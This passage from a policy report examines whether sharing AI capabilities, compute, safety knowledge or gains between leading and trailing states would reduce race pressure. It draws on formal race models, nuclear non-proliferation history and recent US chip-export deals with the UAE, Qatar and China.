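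Bego thinks more countries could catch up over time, because defence spending may help smaller AI industries grow and a fall in AI share prices could shift attention to cheaper models. This forecast, which Bego admits is speculative, concerns military and commercial niches more than the most capable general models. Sovereign programmes could add real competitors in those niches, including in autonomous weapons, where a hurried deployment can kill people even if the software is years behind the frontier.

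Countries that use AI could also alarm their rivals without building a frontier model. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) suggest measuring a country's power in AI by its total computing power and the frontier models it has, whether it makes them or gets them from abroad. A government that judged its adversary this way might respond to the adversary's purchase of many American chips much as it would to a new model built there. Clancy and Naugle think such comparisons could start an arms race, in which each side might also attack the other's electricity, water supply or data centres. They diagram how this could happen but give no data showing that it does.

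### Data that would separate the explanations

Records of how long developers and governments test their systems would be much more useful for explaining why they hurry than public statements, which can't settle the question. The records would help because each explanation predicts shorter tests at different times.

| What sets the pace | When testing should get shorter | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
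| Inequality between countries | After a sudden change in the gap, such as the American chip rule of November 2026 | Testing times at Chinese developers before and after the rule |
| Rivalry between companies | After a domestic competitor's release, and much less after a foreign one | Dates on which developers finish training, start tests and release models |
| War | When a conflict begins or comes closer, whatever the country's position in AI | Trial and deployment dates for military systems |
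| Prestige and officials' incentives | As a publicly announced deadline approaches | Tests that ministries planned, completed or dropped, and systems they later withdrew |

The chip rule offers a particularly good way to test the claim that falling further behind makes developers rush, because it changed Chinese developers' prospects at a known date without directly changing how American companies compete with one another. If Chinese developers began testing their models for fewer weeks before release, that would support the claim. Longer gaps between releases wouldn't count against it, because a shortage of chips also delays training. Researchers would therefore need the testing dates, which developers already have and a government could require them to report.

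## Would equalisation reduce the pressure?

Whether equalisation reduces competitive pressure depends on what countries equalise. A leading state can help its rival build better AI, which narrows the capability gap, or promise it a share of the earnings from the best AI, which reduces the loss from coming second. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, narrowing the gap makes the leader less careful, while sharing the earnings makes it more careful.

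### Narrowing the gap or sharing the gains

The leader's safety level in that model is the capability gap divided by enmity (Δ/*e*), up to a maximum of 1. If the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 1, meaning that each state thinks its rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, the leader's safety level is 0.2.

| What changes | Gap (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
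| Nothing | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| A transfer halves the gap | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| The leader shares the gains | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| A transfer halves both the gap and enmity | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

A gift of chips might make the recipient both stronger and friendlier. A gift that halves the gap between donor and recipient reduces the pressure only if it also cuts enmity by more than half.

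This condition would be hard for the United States and China to meet. CAISI estimated in April 2026 that China was about eight months behind. At the growth rates Egan reports, doubling China's compute would shorten that lag by about 3.3 months, or two-fifths, so enmity would have to fall by more than two-fifths before the American side became more careful.

The gap also narrows when the leader slows down alone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models restraint between two countries, including a case where the follower keeps racing. In that case, domestic limits on the leader's developers lower the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the overall chance of one worldwide.

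Sharing income can reduce enmity only partly, because a government may fear its rival's army as well as its rival's profits. If enmity were 1, with half from lost income and half from fear of the rival's army, sharing all the income would reduce it to 0.5. The leader's safety would rise from 0.2 to 0.4, still leaving a 60 per cent risk.

Gan also finds that the prize for arriving early has a large effect on the risk of catastrophe. In an illustrative case with three racing companies, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. It falls to 49 per cent if the prize's share of what the companies stand to gain is halved, and to 12 per cent if speed no longer affects who wins the prize. If the prize is unchanged but each company takes into account all the harm its own research might cause, the chance falls to 33 per cent. Because the case is illustrative, the direction of these changes matters more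 than their size.

### What each measure changes

Most equalisation measures change more than one quantity.

| Measure | What it mainly changes | Likely effect on pressure at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Cash or a share of profits | Winner's advantage, and through it enmity | Lower, if the recipient is near the frontier and believes the promise |
| Access to finished models | Winner's advantage, and the gap if the recipient can distil the model | Usually lower |
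| Compute | Capability gap, and sometimes the number of competitors | Could go either way |
| Safety knowledge | The danger of each deployment | Usually lower risk, but bolder deployment |
| Disclosure of data centres and unreleased models | Information about rivals | Lower if rivals can answer restraint with restraint, higher in a close race without an agreement |
| A seat in a governing body | Enmity, if members come to trust each other | Probably small |
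| A joint frontier laboratory | Number of competitors and winner's advantage | Lower while the laboratory lasts |

A joint laboratory would reduce the number of competitors the most. In Gan's example, the risk is 53 per cent with two companies, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. But if the laboratory broke up, the new race would be closer than the old one, because the former members would all have learned the same methods.

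### When catching up makes a state more careful

The Δ/*e* rule covers only the leader's caution. Stafford and colleagues also model a trailing state that can deploy technology it barely understands, which can reverse the conclusion about narrowing the gap. The effect of the trailing state catching up depends on enmity and on the chance that one attempt with its weaker technology would end the race, in victory or disaster.

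In the earlier example, that chance is 14 per cent (a 3 per cent chance of winning and an 11 per cent chance of disaster). Multiplying it by enmity gives a score.

- If the score is above a threshold, the trailing state gambles, and the risk falls when it catches up. A simplified calculation puts the threshold at about 0.11.
- If the score is between 0.02 and the threshold, the trailing state waits until it has caught up and then deploys, so the risk rises.
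- If the score is 0.02 or less, both states wait until the technology is safe. (The 0.02 is twice the risk of deploying one step below the limit of one's knowledge.)

Helping the trailing state catch up makes the race safer when enmity is 0.9 (a score of 0.126) but more dangerous when enmity is 0.5 (a score of 0.07). Stafford and colleagues prove this only for some levels of risk and some rates of progress.

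Partial help may be the worst kind, because it can make a hostile state's useless technology good enough to take risks with. Stafford and colleagues think reducing enmity may be better than widening or narrowing the gap. In their model, lower enmity never raises the lowest achievable risk. Sharing the gains therefore helps, or at least does no harm, in both models, but narrowing the gap helps only in their model, and only when the trailing state is hostile and fairly capable.

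In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players took more risks when they fell behind and fewer when ahead, but this finding comes from exploratory analyses, not the comparison registered in advance.

Fudenberg and Koh give another argument for letting a rival catch up. In their model, lasting restraint begins once the two competitors are level, and the leader loses less by waiting when the gap is smaller. But they don't model transfers, and the leader's profits fall as its rival improves. The leader would have reason to share technology only if it expected restraint in return.

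But restraint may not last as long between equals. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that an agreement to hold back runs out sooner when the two countries are more alike. If they are equally capable, the agreement holds only if a country would need a long lead to gain a decisive advantage by breaking it. This is because a small lead is enough to overtake an equal, while a country that is far behind has to cheat for longer.

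Complete and permanent equality would slow AI development, by Gan's calculation. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace that suited them jointly. Getting through the most dangerous period would take 69 months instead of 18. A single transfer that only narrowed the gap wouldn't have this effect, because the next discovery would still be worth racing for. Gan's result assumes that companies hide nothing and publish without delay, and it leaves out foreign rivals. If the United States and China shared every finding, the country with seven times the compute could still use most of them first.

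### Knowledge in exchange for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) look for a bargain that two rivals would keep without anyone to enforce it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons. In the AI version, the trailing state stops trying to build transformative AI, a breakthrough that would decide the race, and the leader shares its more ordinary discoveries in return.

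In each period of the model, a state can pay to do research. The research may produce a useful discovery, and it may cause an accident that hurts both states. Any discovery might turn out to be the breakthrough. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it discovers something, it gives the trailing state one older discovery, so that state keeps improving but the gap stays the same. If the leader fails to share, or the trailing state does any research, both abandon the bargain for good.

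The size of the gap determines which state is tempted to break the bargain. A trailing state that is close behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. A leader that is far ahead would rather keep its discoveries to itself, because it has little to fear from a race. In one numerical example, the bargain works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the trailing state races, and with three or more, the leader stops sharing.

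The conditions depend above all on α, the benefit that an ordinary discovery brings in each period. Stafford and Trager prove that α has a threshold, α\*. If and only if α is at or below α\*, there is a minimum gap beyond which the trailing state can stay out of research for good, either because the leader shares or because the trailing state has no hope of winning.

Above α\*, only a middling gap can prevent a race. A bargain is possible there if all of these conditions hold:

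- The chance of making a discovery in each period is high enough.
- α is in a middle range, whose lower end is at least α\*.
- The chance that any one discovery is the breakthrough is low enough.
- The stakes are high enough, meaning what the winner gains from the breakthrough plus what the loser suffers.

The bargain is then self-enforcing if the gap lies between a minimum and a maximum size. Outside that range, both states race until one wins. These conditions, which Stafford and Trager derived partly by computation, are sufficient but not always necessary. If α is too high, the bargain is not self-enforcing at any gap.

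Surprisingly, the bargain to share technology works only if the stakes are high enough. In the example, the loser suffers a loss of 4 in every period after the breakthrough. If that loss were only 1, the trailing state would accept the bargain whatever the gap, but the leader would never offer it, because it would have too little to fear from losing. Sharing the gains from the breakthrough could therefore undermine the bargain, even though it makes the leader more careful under the Δ/*e* rule. A government that wanted to share both the gains and the technology would have to check that the two policies were compatible.

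Sharing knowledge with a rival can prevent a race in cases where paying it to stop researching would fail. If the leader pays, the gap grows until the rival is too far behind to race, and the leader can then stop paying. A rival that foresees this will start racing before then, so the leader has no reason to begin paying. This happens when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far away, while in other cases only payment works.

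The bargain can sometimes survive without good inspections. It can survive if the trailing state can do research in secret, as long as the breakthrough is distant or accidents are harmful enough to make cheating unattractive. It can also survive if the leader can hide its discoveries, as long as the leader shares something on a fixed schedule. But bad luck may then leave the leader with nothing to share, and the trailing state would mistake this for cheating. Stafford and Trager test these problems one at a time, so they don't show that the bargain would survive if both sides could hide their work.

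Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a simple ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Other countries objected, and the final text of 1968 also promised them help with peaceful nuclear technology. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. Security guarantees from allies explain part of this gap. Dane Swango, a historian whom Stafford and Trager cite, denies that the treaty was a technology bargain.

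The nuclear case also suggests that sharing technology can be risky. Several studies found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, though one of them also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. The help may have spread skills useful for building weapons, while the promise attached to it may have discouraged countries from using those skills.

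A similar bargain would be harder to define in AI. Inspectors can tell a nuclear power station from a bomb, but a general-purpose model that writes hospital software may also help design its successor. China's government seems very unlikely to accept a bargain that requires it to give up the most advanced research while the United States continues. The bargain also leaves the leader free to do research at full speed, and Stafford and Trager don't model how much the leader spends on safety. Fewer states would cause accidents, but the bargain wouldn't make the leader careful.

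### Pledging extreme profits

Bova and colleagues add a windfall clause to the Δ/*e* model, so that the winner gives a fixed share of the prize to good causes. They assume competitors value those causes at least a little. "Donation enmity" measures how competitors feel about the gift, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

The clause reduces effective enmity because part of the prize goes to the same causes whoever wins. The formula is

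effective enmity = *e* × (1 − share pledged) ÷ (1 − share pledged × donation enmity).

In the earlier race, with a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 1, suppose both competitors pledge two-thirds of the prize and donation enmity is 0.25. Effective enmity then falls to 0.4 and the leader's safety rises to 0.5. Although the leader would give away most of the prize, its expected payoff rises from 0.2 to about 0.42 because its chance of winning without a disaster rises from 20 to 50 per cent. The trailing competitor's payoff rises from zero to 0.25. If both pledged 84 per cent, safety would be complete and the leader's payoff would rise to 0.79.

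Competitors gain more from joining when the race is more dangerous. If they know who is ahead, a clause strong enough to bring complete safety is worthwhile for both as long as donation enmity is at most 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the safety level the leader would otherwise choose. In this race the limit is 0.83, so they would join even if they disliked the causes a good deal. If nobody knows who is ahead, the limit is about 0.4 in Bova and colleagues' main example, which has two competitors and an enmity of 0.5. Adding competitors raises the limit.

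These results assume that everyone joins and that the winner pays. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with enough power might disrupt legal proceedings against it. They model companies and leave cross-border agreements to later work. A clause signed only by American companies wouldn't reassure the Chinese government unless that government valued where the money went. A military advantage is also harder to divide than profits.

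### Cheaper compute

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines how cheaper compute affects safety. In its model, each competitor buys compute and divides it between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which raises its chance of avoiding a disaster.

Three numbers determine the result:

- β is how quickly performance improves with more compute.
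- α is how quickly safety improves with more compute. (It is unrelated to Stafford and Trager's α.)
- θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

When the competitors are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, which makes the threshold 1. If a competitor doubles its spending on both performance and safety, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 16 per cent when θ is 1.5 and rise by 19 per cent when θ is 0.5. When θ is 1.5, it has to put a growing share of its compute into safety to stay as safe as before, which competition discourages.

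A small compute subsidy for one competitor can make the race more dangerous, but a large enough one gives the recipient such an advantage that it can be careful without losing the race, and the risk approaches zero. This supports a wide lead more than equality.

If safety becomes much harder as performance improves, subsidising the weaker competitor is worse than subsidising the stronger one, because it makes the race closer. If safety and performance improve together, subsidising the weaker one can be better, since it no longer has to cut corners to keep up. At high values of θ, no subsidy is better than a moderate one to any competitor.

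Subsidising the more careful competitor often makes the race more dangerous if it is only somewhat more worried about safety than its rival, because the rival cuts more corners to keep up.

Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer at many combinations of values, but didn't prove them mathematically. Competitors in their model can't enter or leave the race, and they buy only compute. Nobody has a good measurement of θ for the most capable AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which language models' helpfulness and harmlessness improved similarly as the models grew, but a chatbot's harmlessness in conversation is a poor guide to how hard it is to prevent a catastrophe.

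This uncertainty matters most for large transfers to states near the frontier, because chips given for hospitals can also train a rival's next model. A donor could monitor how the recipient uses the chips, but this would make the recipient somewhat less independent.

### Safety knowledge and bolder deployment

Safety knowledge can encourage people to take risks they would otherwise avoid, an effect called risk compensation. Sharing it can therefore increase accidents, even though it seems the least controversial thing to share. Suppose an army uses an AI system in two operations a year, with a 10 per cent chance of a serious accident in each. It can expect 0.2 accidents a year. If another country shares test results that halve the danger, and the army then uses the system in six operations a year, it can expect 0.3 accidents a year.

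In Stafford and colleagues' model, a safety improvement is sure to help only when both states would already use their most capable technology at every stage. If they are holding back, a small improvement may persuade them to use more capable technology, and each state that does so puts pressure on the other to follow. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have refrained from fielding partly because they fear terrible mistakes. A modest safety improvement could remove that fear while the weapons were still dangerous.

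Friendlier rivals show more restraint, which a safety advance can erode, so the advance must be larger before it reduces the overall risk. Sharing the gains from AI could make rivals friendlier, and so make small safety advances more likely to increase that risk. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back a partial advance until they can share a larger one, or work on making a less powerful version of the technology safer so that states choose it instead.

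Gan finds a milder effect. When safety research produces knowledge 25 per cent faster, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent if companies kept to their old speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66 per cent. Across the improvements that Gan tests, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the benefit. Companies in Gan's model adjust their speed gradually, whereas states in Stafford and colleagues' model switch between a few levels of deployment, which means a small improvement there can cause a large jump in risk.

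In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety makes it easier for two firms to keep holding back together. Firms that advance only as fast as safety allows can then build better AI without adding danger, so they lose less by staying within that limit. Risk compensation is therefore a reason to share safety knowledge together with rules on deployment, and only occasionally a reason to withhold that knowledge. For example, a government that shared its tests for a diagnostic system could also agree with the recipient on a score the system must reach before hospitals use it.

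### Letting rivals see more

*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their unreleased systems are. This would help each government judge whether the other was close to building something catastrophically dangerous. It could also be a first step towards inspections.

Disclosure leaves the capability gap and the prize unchanged. It could make two states with nearly equal capabilities speed up, but if they had agreed to slow down together, it would help each detect the other's cheating sooner.

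In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a developer that cheats by racing in secret gains a lead before its rival notices. If new systems stay hidden for six months and safety knowledge advances at half a developer's top speed, that lead equals three months of full-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the time that systems stay hidden.

A shorter delay changes the outcome only at intermediate levels of danger. Nobody knows whether the United States and China are in that range, but disclosure would be a much smaller sacrifice than handing over chips, and either government could stop disclosing if the other didn't reciprocate.

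### Help that doesn't reach the frontier

The proposed funds would mostly help countries outside the race to build frontier models. A cluster of 1,024 chips has about 0.2 per cent as many chips as Colossus 2, so giving one to a small country would not change the gap between the United States and China or either country's fear that the other will win.

Such help could affect the rivalry indirectly if the two powers used it to compete for allies. If the United States offered chips on the condition that the recipient avoid Chinese technology, China might see the offer as an extension of American power. A fund with many donors and no such conditions would be less provocative, though it wouldn't give either power a reason to slow down.

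Helping a middle power build frontier models could change the race more directly. In the three-state version of Stafford and colleagues' model, the race can be safest with three equals, one leader and two followers, or two leaders and one follower, depending on how hostile and capable the states are. Helping one more country catch up could therefore make the race safer even when helping every country catch up would not, but a donor would need to know a lot about all three governments before relying on this.

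## Would leading states share, and would others rely on them?

A promise to share the gains from AI can slow a race only if the trailing state believes it. In the earlier example based on Dennis and colleagues' argument, a state with a 20 per cent chance of winning 100 stayed out of the race because the leader promised to make losing or staying out worth 30 instead of 10. The break-even value was 25, because a 20 per cent chance of gaining another 75 is worth 15, the same as the cost of racing. So the state stays out only if it thinks the leader is at least 75 per cent likely to deliver the extra 20, which raises the expected value of staying out from 10 to at least 25.

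### The commitment problem

A deal to share AI faces what political scientists call a commitment problem. Both states would gain from the deal, but neither can be sure that the other will keep it later. The leader may withdraw the access it promised, as the United States did to its own allies with the June 2026 directive. The recipient may promise not to build dangerous AI and then train it in secret. If secret training is worth 30 to the recipient, and the access it would lose if caught is worth 100, it expects to gain from cheating whenever the chance of being caught is below 30 per cent.

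The leader's main way to punish cheating is to cut off access, so access that nobody can withdraw leaves the recipient free to cheat. But if the leader can withdraw access whenever it likes, it can also threaten to do so in a dispute over tariffs. Dennis and colleagues note that such pressure alarms people who want sharing to make countries independent, while people who see sharing as a tool of foreign policy may welcome it. A reliable bargain would let the leader withdraw access only for cheating, and someone other than the leader would have to judge whether the recipient had cheated.

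### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework in January 2025, a week before it left office. Under it, the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced AI chips almost freely. Countries under American arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, could expect to get none. All other countries were in a middle tier, with a basic cap of about 50,000 H100-equivalents per country through 2027.

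A middle-tier government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with the United States, and a trusted local company could apply for a separate allowance of up to 320,000 H100-equivalents. American cloud companies could also build in middle-tier countries if they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and put no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. The framework also restricted exports of the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted open-weight models.

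Countries in the middle tier resented the caps, but they could look up their allowance and plan around it. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the framework, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, formally rescinded the regulations eighteen months later in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The bureau says it never enforced them.

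The same rule created the new chip licences for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. It took effect on 19 November, three days after the bureau filed it for public inspection, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if exporters report the sales. A Brazilian company therefore needs a licence to get its own Nvidia chips, while an American company building in Brazil doesn't.

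The rule also applies to chips after delivery, and no other government had to agree to it. A data centre anywhere in the world needs an American licence if it starts supplying a lot of computing power to a Chinese company, unless the chips only run commercial recommendation systems such as those of online shops. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, or lower their status in the export-control system.

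### What the United Arab Emirates accepted

The UAE bargained for its access. Its national AI company, G42, had removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese shareholdings by early 2024, and Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in it. In May 2025 the UAE and US presidents unveiled a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes G42 as leading a consortium with American partners.

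The UAE also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home. Reuters reported that the preliminary deal allowed up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the Emirates. The Commerce Department took until November 2025, six months after the ceremony, to approve up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips for G42.

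The terms became much easier on 10 July 2026, when the United States let the Emirati government and approved companies buy advanced chips without a licence, Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. The approved companies include G42, Amazon, Apple and xAI. According to Ata's *Major US boost for UAE*, the UAE was the first Arab country to get this trusted export status. A poor country can't offer the United States anything comparable to what the UAE has. Freifeld reports that the Commerce Department's reasons included decades of help against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States.

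Mattone (2026) writes in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that one condition is that G42 must "become American" within nine months. If this means American ownership or headquarters, the UAE will get its chips, but the company that was supposed to make it sovereign will no longer be Emirati. Mattone adds that critics feared G42's computing power could be rented to Beijing. The November rule makes such rentals harder because it covers data centres in every country.

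Qatar got a similar but smaller deal on 23 November 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) promises to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, six times the basic national cap in the old framework. But 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate. Qatar's own AI company gets at most 100,000, and American officials will monitor who has access to the chips and who the customers are.

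Both Gulf states have gained far more computing power than most countries could hope for, but they hold it on American terms. The UAE's status depends on a regulation that the US government can change, much as it changed the rules for Brazil, though chips already in Abu Dhabi would be hard to take back.

### The American AI Exports Program

Countries without the Gulf states' wealth can turn to the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025. Groups of companies led by an American firm assemble complete packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications, and American officials promote them abroad. According to Pillsbury, a law firm, the government can also refer these packages to lenders such as the US Export-Import Bank, which launched a financing scheme for AI exports in May 2026.

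The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) limits foreign involvement in the consortia. At least 51 per cent of the hardware's value should normally be American. Americans must own and control at least 51 per cent of the company that owns the model, although a qualifying American firm can instead deploy and support an open-weight model from a country that isn't an adversary. Chinese companies can't join or act as subcontractors.

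In exceptional cases a foreign company can supply most of the hardware or the models, but only for its own country. A closed model from Mistral might therefore be included in a package for France but not in one for Canada, though an American firm could offer Mistral's open-weight models in both. This limits how far middle powers can use the programme to pool their AI industries, because an American firm would still have to deploy and support any model they shared.

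The Commerce Department chose the first 33 consortia in November 2026. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, because the administration now calls AI "Super Intelligence". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that diplomats will offer the packages from a "menu", and that from 30 November companies could apply for support with single deals that don't include the whole stack.

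A buyer could get a working system much sooner than it could build one, and would decide how to configure it and what rules to apply. But Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) points out that the chips, frontier models and cloud services remain American or under American control, even when a local company runs the data center. Many countries want sovereign AI because they fear that Washington will change its rules.

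The programme does little to ease that fear. The International Trade Administration promises faster licence reviews and introductions to foreign governments, but it doesn't guarantee that any licence or loan will be approved. These benefits go to the sellers, and none obliges the United States to keep supplying a customer. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that companies would have made anyway. In that case, it would also add little access.

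### China's models and infrastructure

China's most dependable offer is its open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw a stored copy. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell it, though the company keeps the training data private. The models' parameters can also retain Chinese political restrictions, so a ministry that downloads a model may have to retrain it before it answers questions about Taiwan freely.

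Chinese infrastructure gives the buyer less control. A government that installs a system from Zhipu or Huawei on its own premises can keep its data at home, but it needs the supplier for updates, spare parts and more chips, and Huawei has few chips to spare. Chinese law also requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work.

Malaysia's experience shows how little choice some buyers have. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI system that would use 3,000 Huawei chips, and her office withdrew the statement a day later. The United States had just warned that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere risked breaking its export controls. Eighteen months later it put Malaysia on its list of countries that need licences for American chips.

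China can cut off exports too. In 2020 it began requiring companies to get permission to export some AI technologies, including personalised recommendation. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earth elements and magnets made from them, and several foreign car factories stopped production within two months. Replacing American chips with Chinese ones therefore changes which government a country must trust, while storing Chinese open-weight models reduces how much trust it needs.

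### What the nuclear bargain achieved

The best-known attempt to trade technology for restraint began in December 1953, when President Dwight Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace. The United States supplied research reactors and fuel to dozens of countries, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspections of all their nuclear material. In return, they get help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament.

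In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, far more than the nine that have them now. Inspections are one reason the number is lower than he feared, because they let a government give up the bomb with some confidence that its neighbours had done the same.

Nuclear sharing went wrong for both India and its suppliers. In the 1950s Canada supplied a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it. Both relied on India's promise of peaceful use and did not require inspections. India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974, which its suppliers saw as a breach of that promise. The United States had also agreed in 1963 to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power station for 30 years. In 1978 Congress barred nuclear exports to countries that didn't open all their nuclear sites to inspectors.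 American deliveries to Tarapur soon ended, breaking the 1963 agreement, and France took over as supplier.

Inspections didn't always catch cheating either. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting the country's declared sites, and inspectors learned how large the programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War. Iran used an American-supplied research reactor in undeclared plutonium experiments. The IAEA's members responded to the failure in Iraq with a stronger inspection agreement in 1997, which gives inspectors access to more sites, but joining it is voluntary.

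AI differs from nuclear technology most in how easily it can be copied. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and inspectors can weigh it and seal the store. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, so they would fit on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody can count the copies.

AI developers also have a different kind of leverage from suppliers of reactor fuel. A power reactor runs for a year or more before it needs new fuel, which gives the supplying and receiving governments time to negotiate. A developer can cut off access to a rented model in minutes, but has no way to disable one that a country has already downloaded. Chips are the closest AI equivalent to reactor fuel, because a country can't copy them and needs new ones every few years to keep up.

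A bargain would therefore be easier to enforce if it were based on chips. Inspectors could count them and measure a data centre's electricity use. But they still wouldn't know whether the chips were being used to answer hospitals' questions or to train a forbidden model, and a developer would be reluctant to let foreigners see the software. In Stafford and Trager's model, a bargain that trades technology for restraint can survive some hidden research, but only under conditions that nobody has shown to hold for AI.

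### Ways to make access harder to withdraw

A leading state can make its promise more credible by giving up some of its ability to break it.

| Guarantee | What the recipient can rely on | What it costs the leading state |
|---|---|---|
| Contract or treaty | Notice, consultation and perhaps compensation | Freedom to act quickly in an emergency |
| Hardware in the recipient's country | Chips that keep running after a cut-off | The chance to recall them, and some risk of smuggling |
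| Downloadable weights | Permanent use of one version of a model | All control over that version, and much of its income |
| Joint ownership | A vote and a share of the output or profits | Some secrecy and some control over decisions |

An ordinary contract gives little protection against a cut-off, because a supplier will obey its own government first. Woodward and Rogoyski note that foreign users in June 2026 had no contractual remedy. A treaty between governments would be stronger, especially if it limited cut-offs to stated reasons and required advance notice. But the leading state would surely insist on a national security exception, and almost any cut-off could qualify.

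Hardware on national soil is a better guarantee if the recipient owns and operates it, so Qatar's 100,000 chips are a much better guarantee than the other 200,000. The leading state can reduce the risk of smuggling by building location checks into chips, but a recipient may suspect that the leading state could use the same feature to disable them.

Downloadable weights are the only guarantee of continued access that survives a complete breakdown in relations. They are also useless for enforcing restraint, because once the leader has released them it can withhold only future versions. A leading state might sensibly release weights only for models that are good enough for schools and clinics but not especially dangerous.

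Joint ownership has not always guaranteed access. In the 1970s Iran lent $1 billion to Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company based in France, and took an indirect 10 per cent stake that entitled it to a tenth of the output. After the 1979 revolution Iran pulled out of its nuclear contracts. When it later asked for its share of the uranium, France refused. Iranian officials have cited this ever since as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

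Joint ownership can also spread the technology beyond its owners. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the British, Dutch and German enrichment company Urenco, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A joint AI laboratory would face the same danger, and stolen model parameters would be easier to use than stolen centrifuge drawings.

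The IAEA's nuclear fuel reserve is one way to protect recipients without removing the penalty for cheating. Since 2019 the reserve has held up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, about enough to fill one large reactor. If a supplier cuts off a member country for political reasons, the country can buy from the reserve as long as it has kept to its inspection agreement, and the supplier doesn't decide whether it qualifies.

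An AI version could store a recent closed model with a neutral body, which would run it for countries that had followed the rules but lost their supplier. The body would have to replace the model every year or so and own enough chips to run it. It would also be a target for theft, because the model would be worth billions of dollars. American developers might accept this arrangement for a model one generation old, but would be unlikely to accept it for their best.

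### What Washington would allow

American politics favours selling AI abroad while keeping the power to cut off supply. The Commerce Department says the Qatar deal "secures America's status as the world's leading SI power". Companies want the revenue, and officials want other countries to depend on American technology instead of Chinese. Neither group has much reason to support a binding guarantee of continued supply.

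A binding guarantee would also be hard to pass. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate. A president can make an executive agreement alone, but the next president can drop it. Trump withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. The AI Diffusion Framework lasted four months before the next administration abandoned it.

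Foreign governments may not know who in the US government could make them a promise. The Commerce Department issued the June directive without interagency review. But in November, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the department's new chip rule and directed the department to issue it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

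Washington asked for money, but no promise of restraint, in the largest transfer it has considered for China. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips there in return for a quarter of the revenue. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that, according to House records, officials had approved licences for that many Nvidia and AMD chips by May 2026. If each were as powerful as an H100, they would add roughly two-fifths to the computing power that China had at the end of 2025. But the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", and Morrison Foerster describes predictions of intense congressional scrutiny. A deal that traded chips for Chinese safety commitments might face even more opposition, since its supporters couldn't defend it as ordinary business.

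### What Beijing would allow

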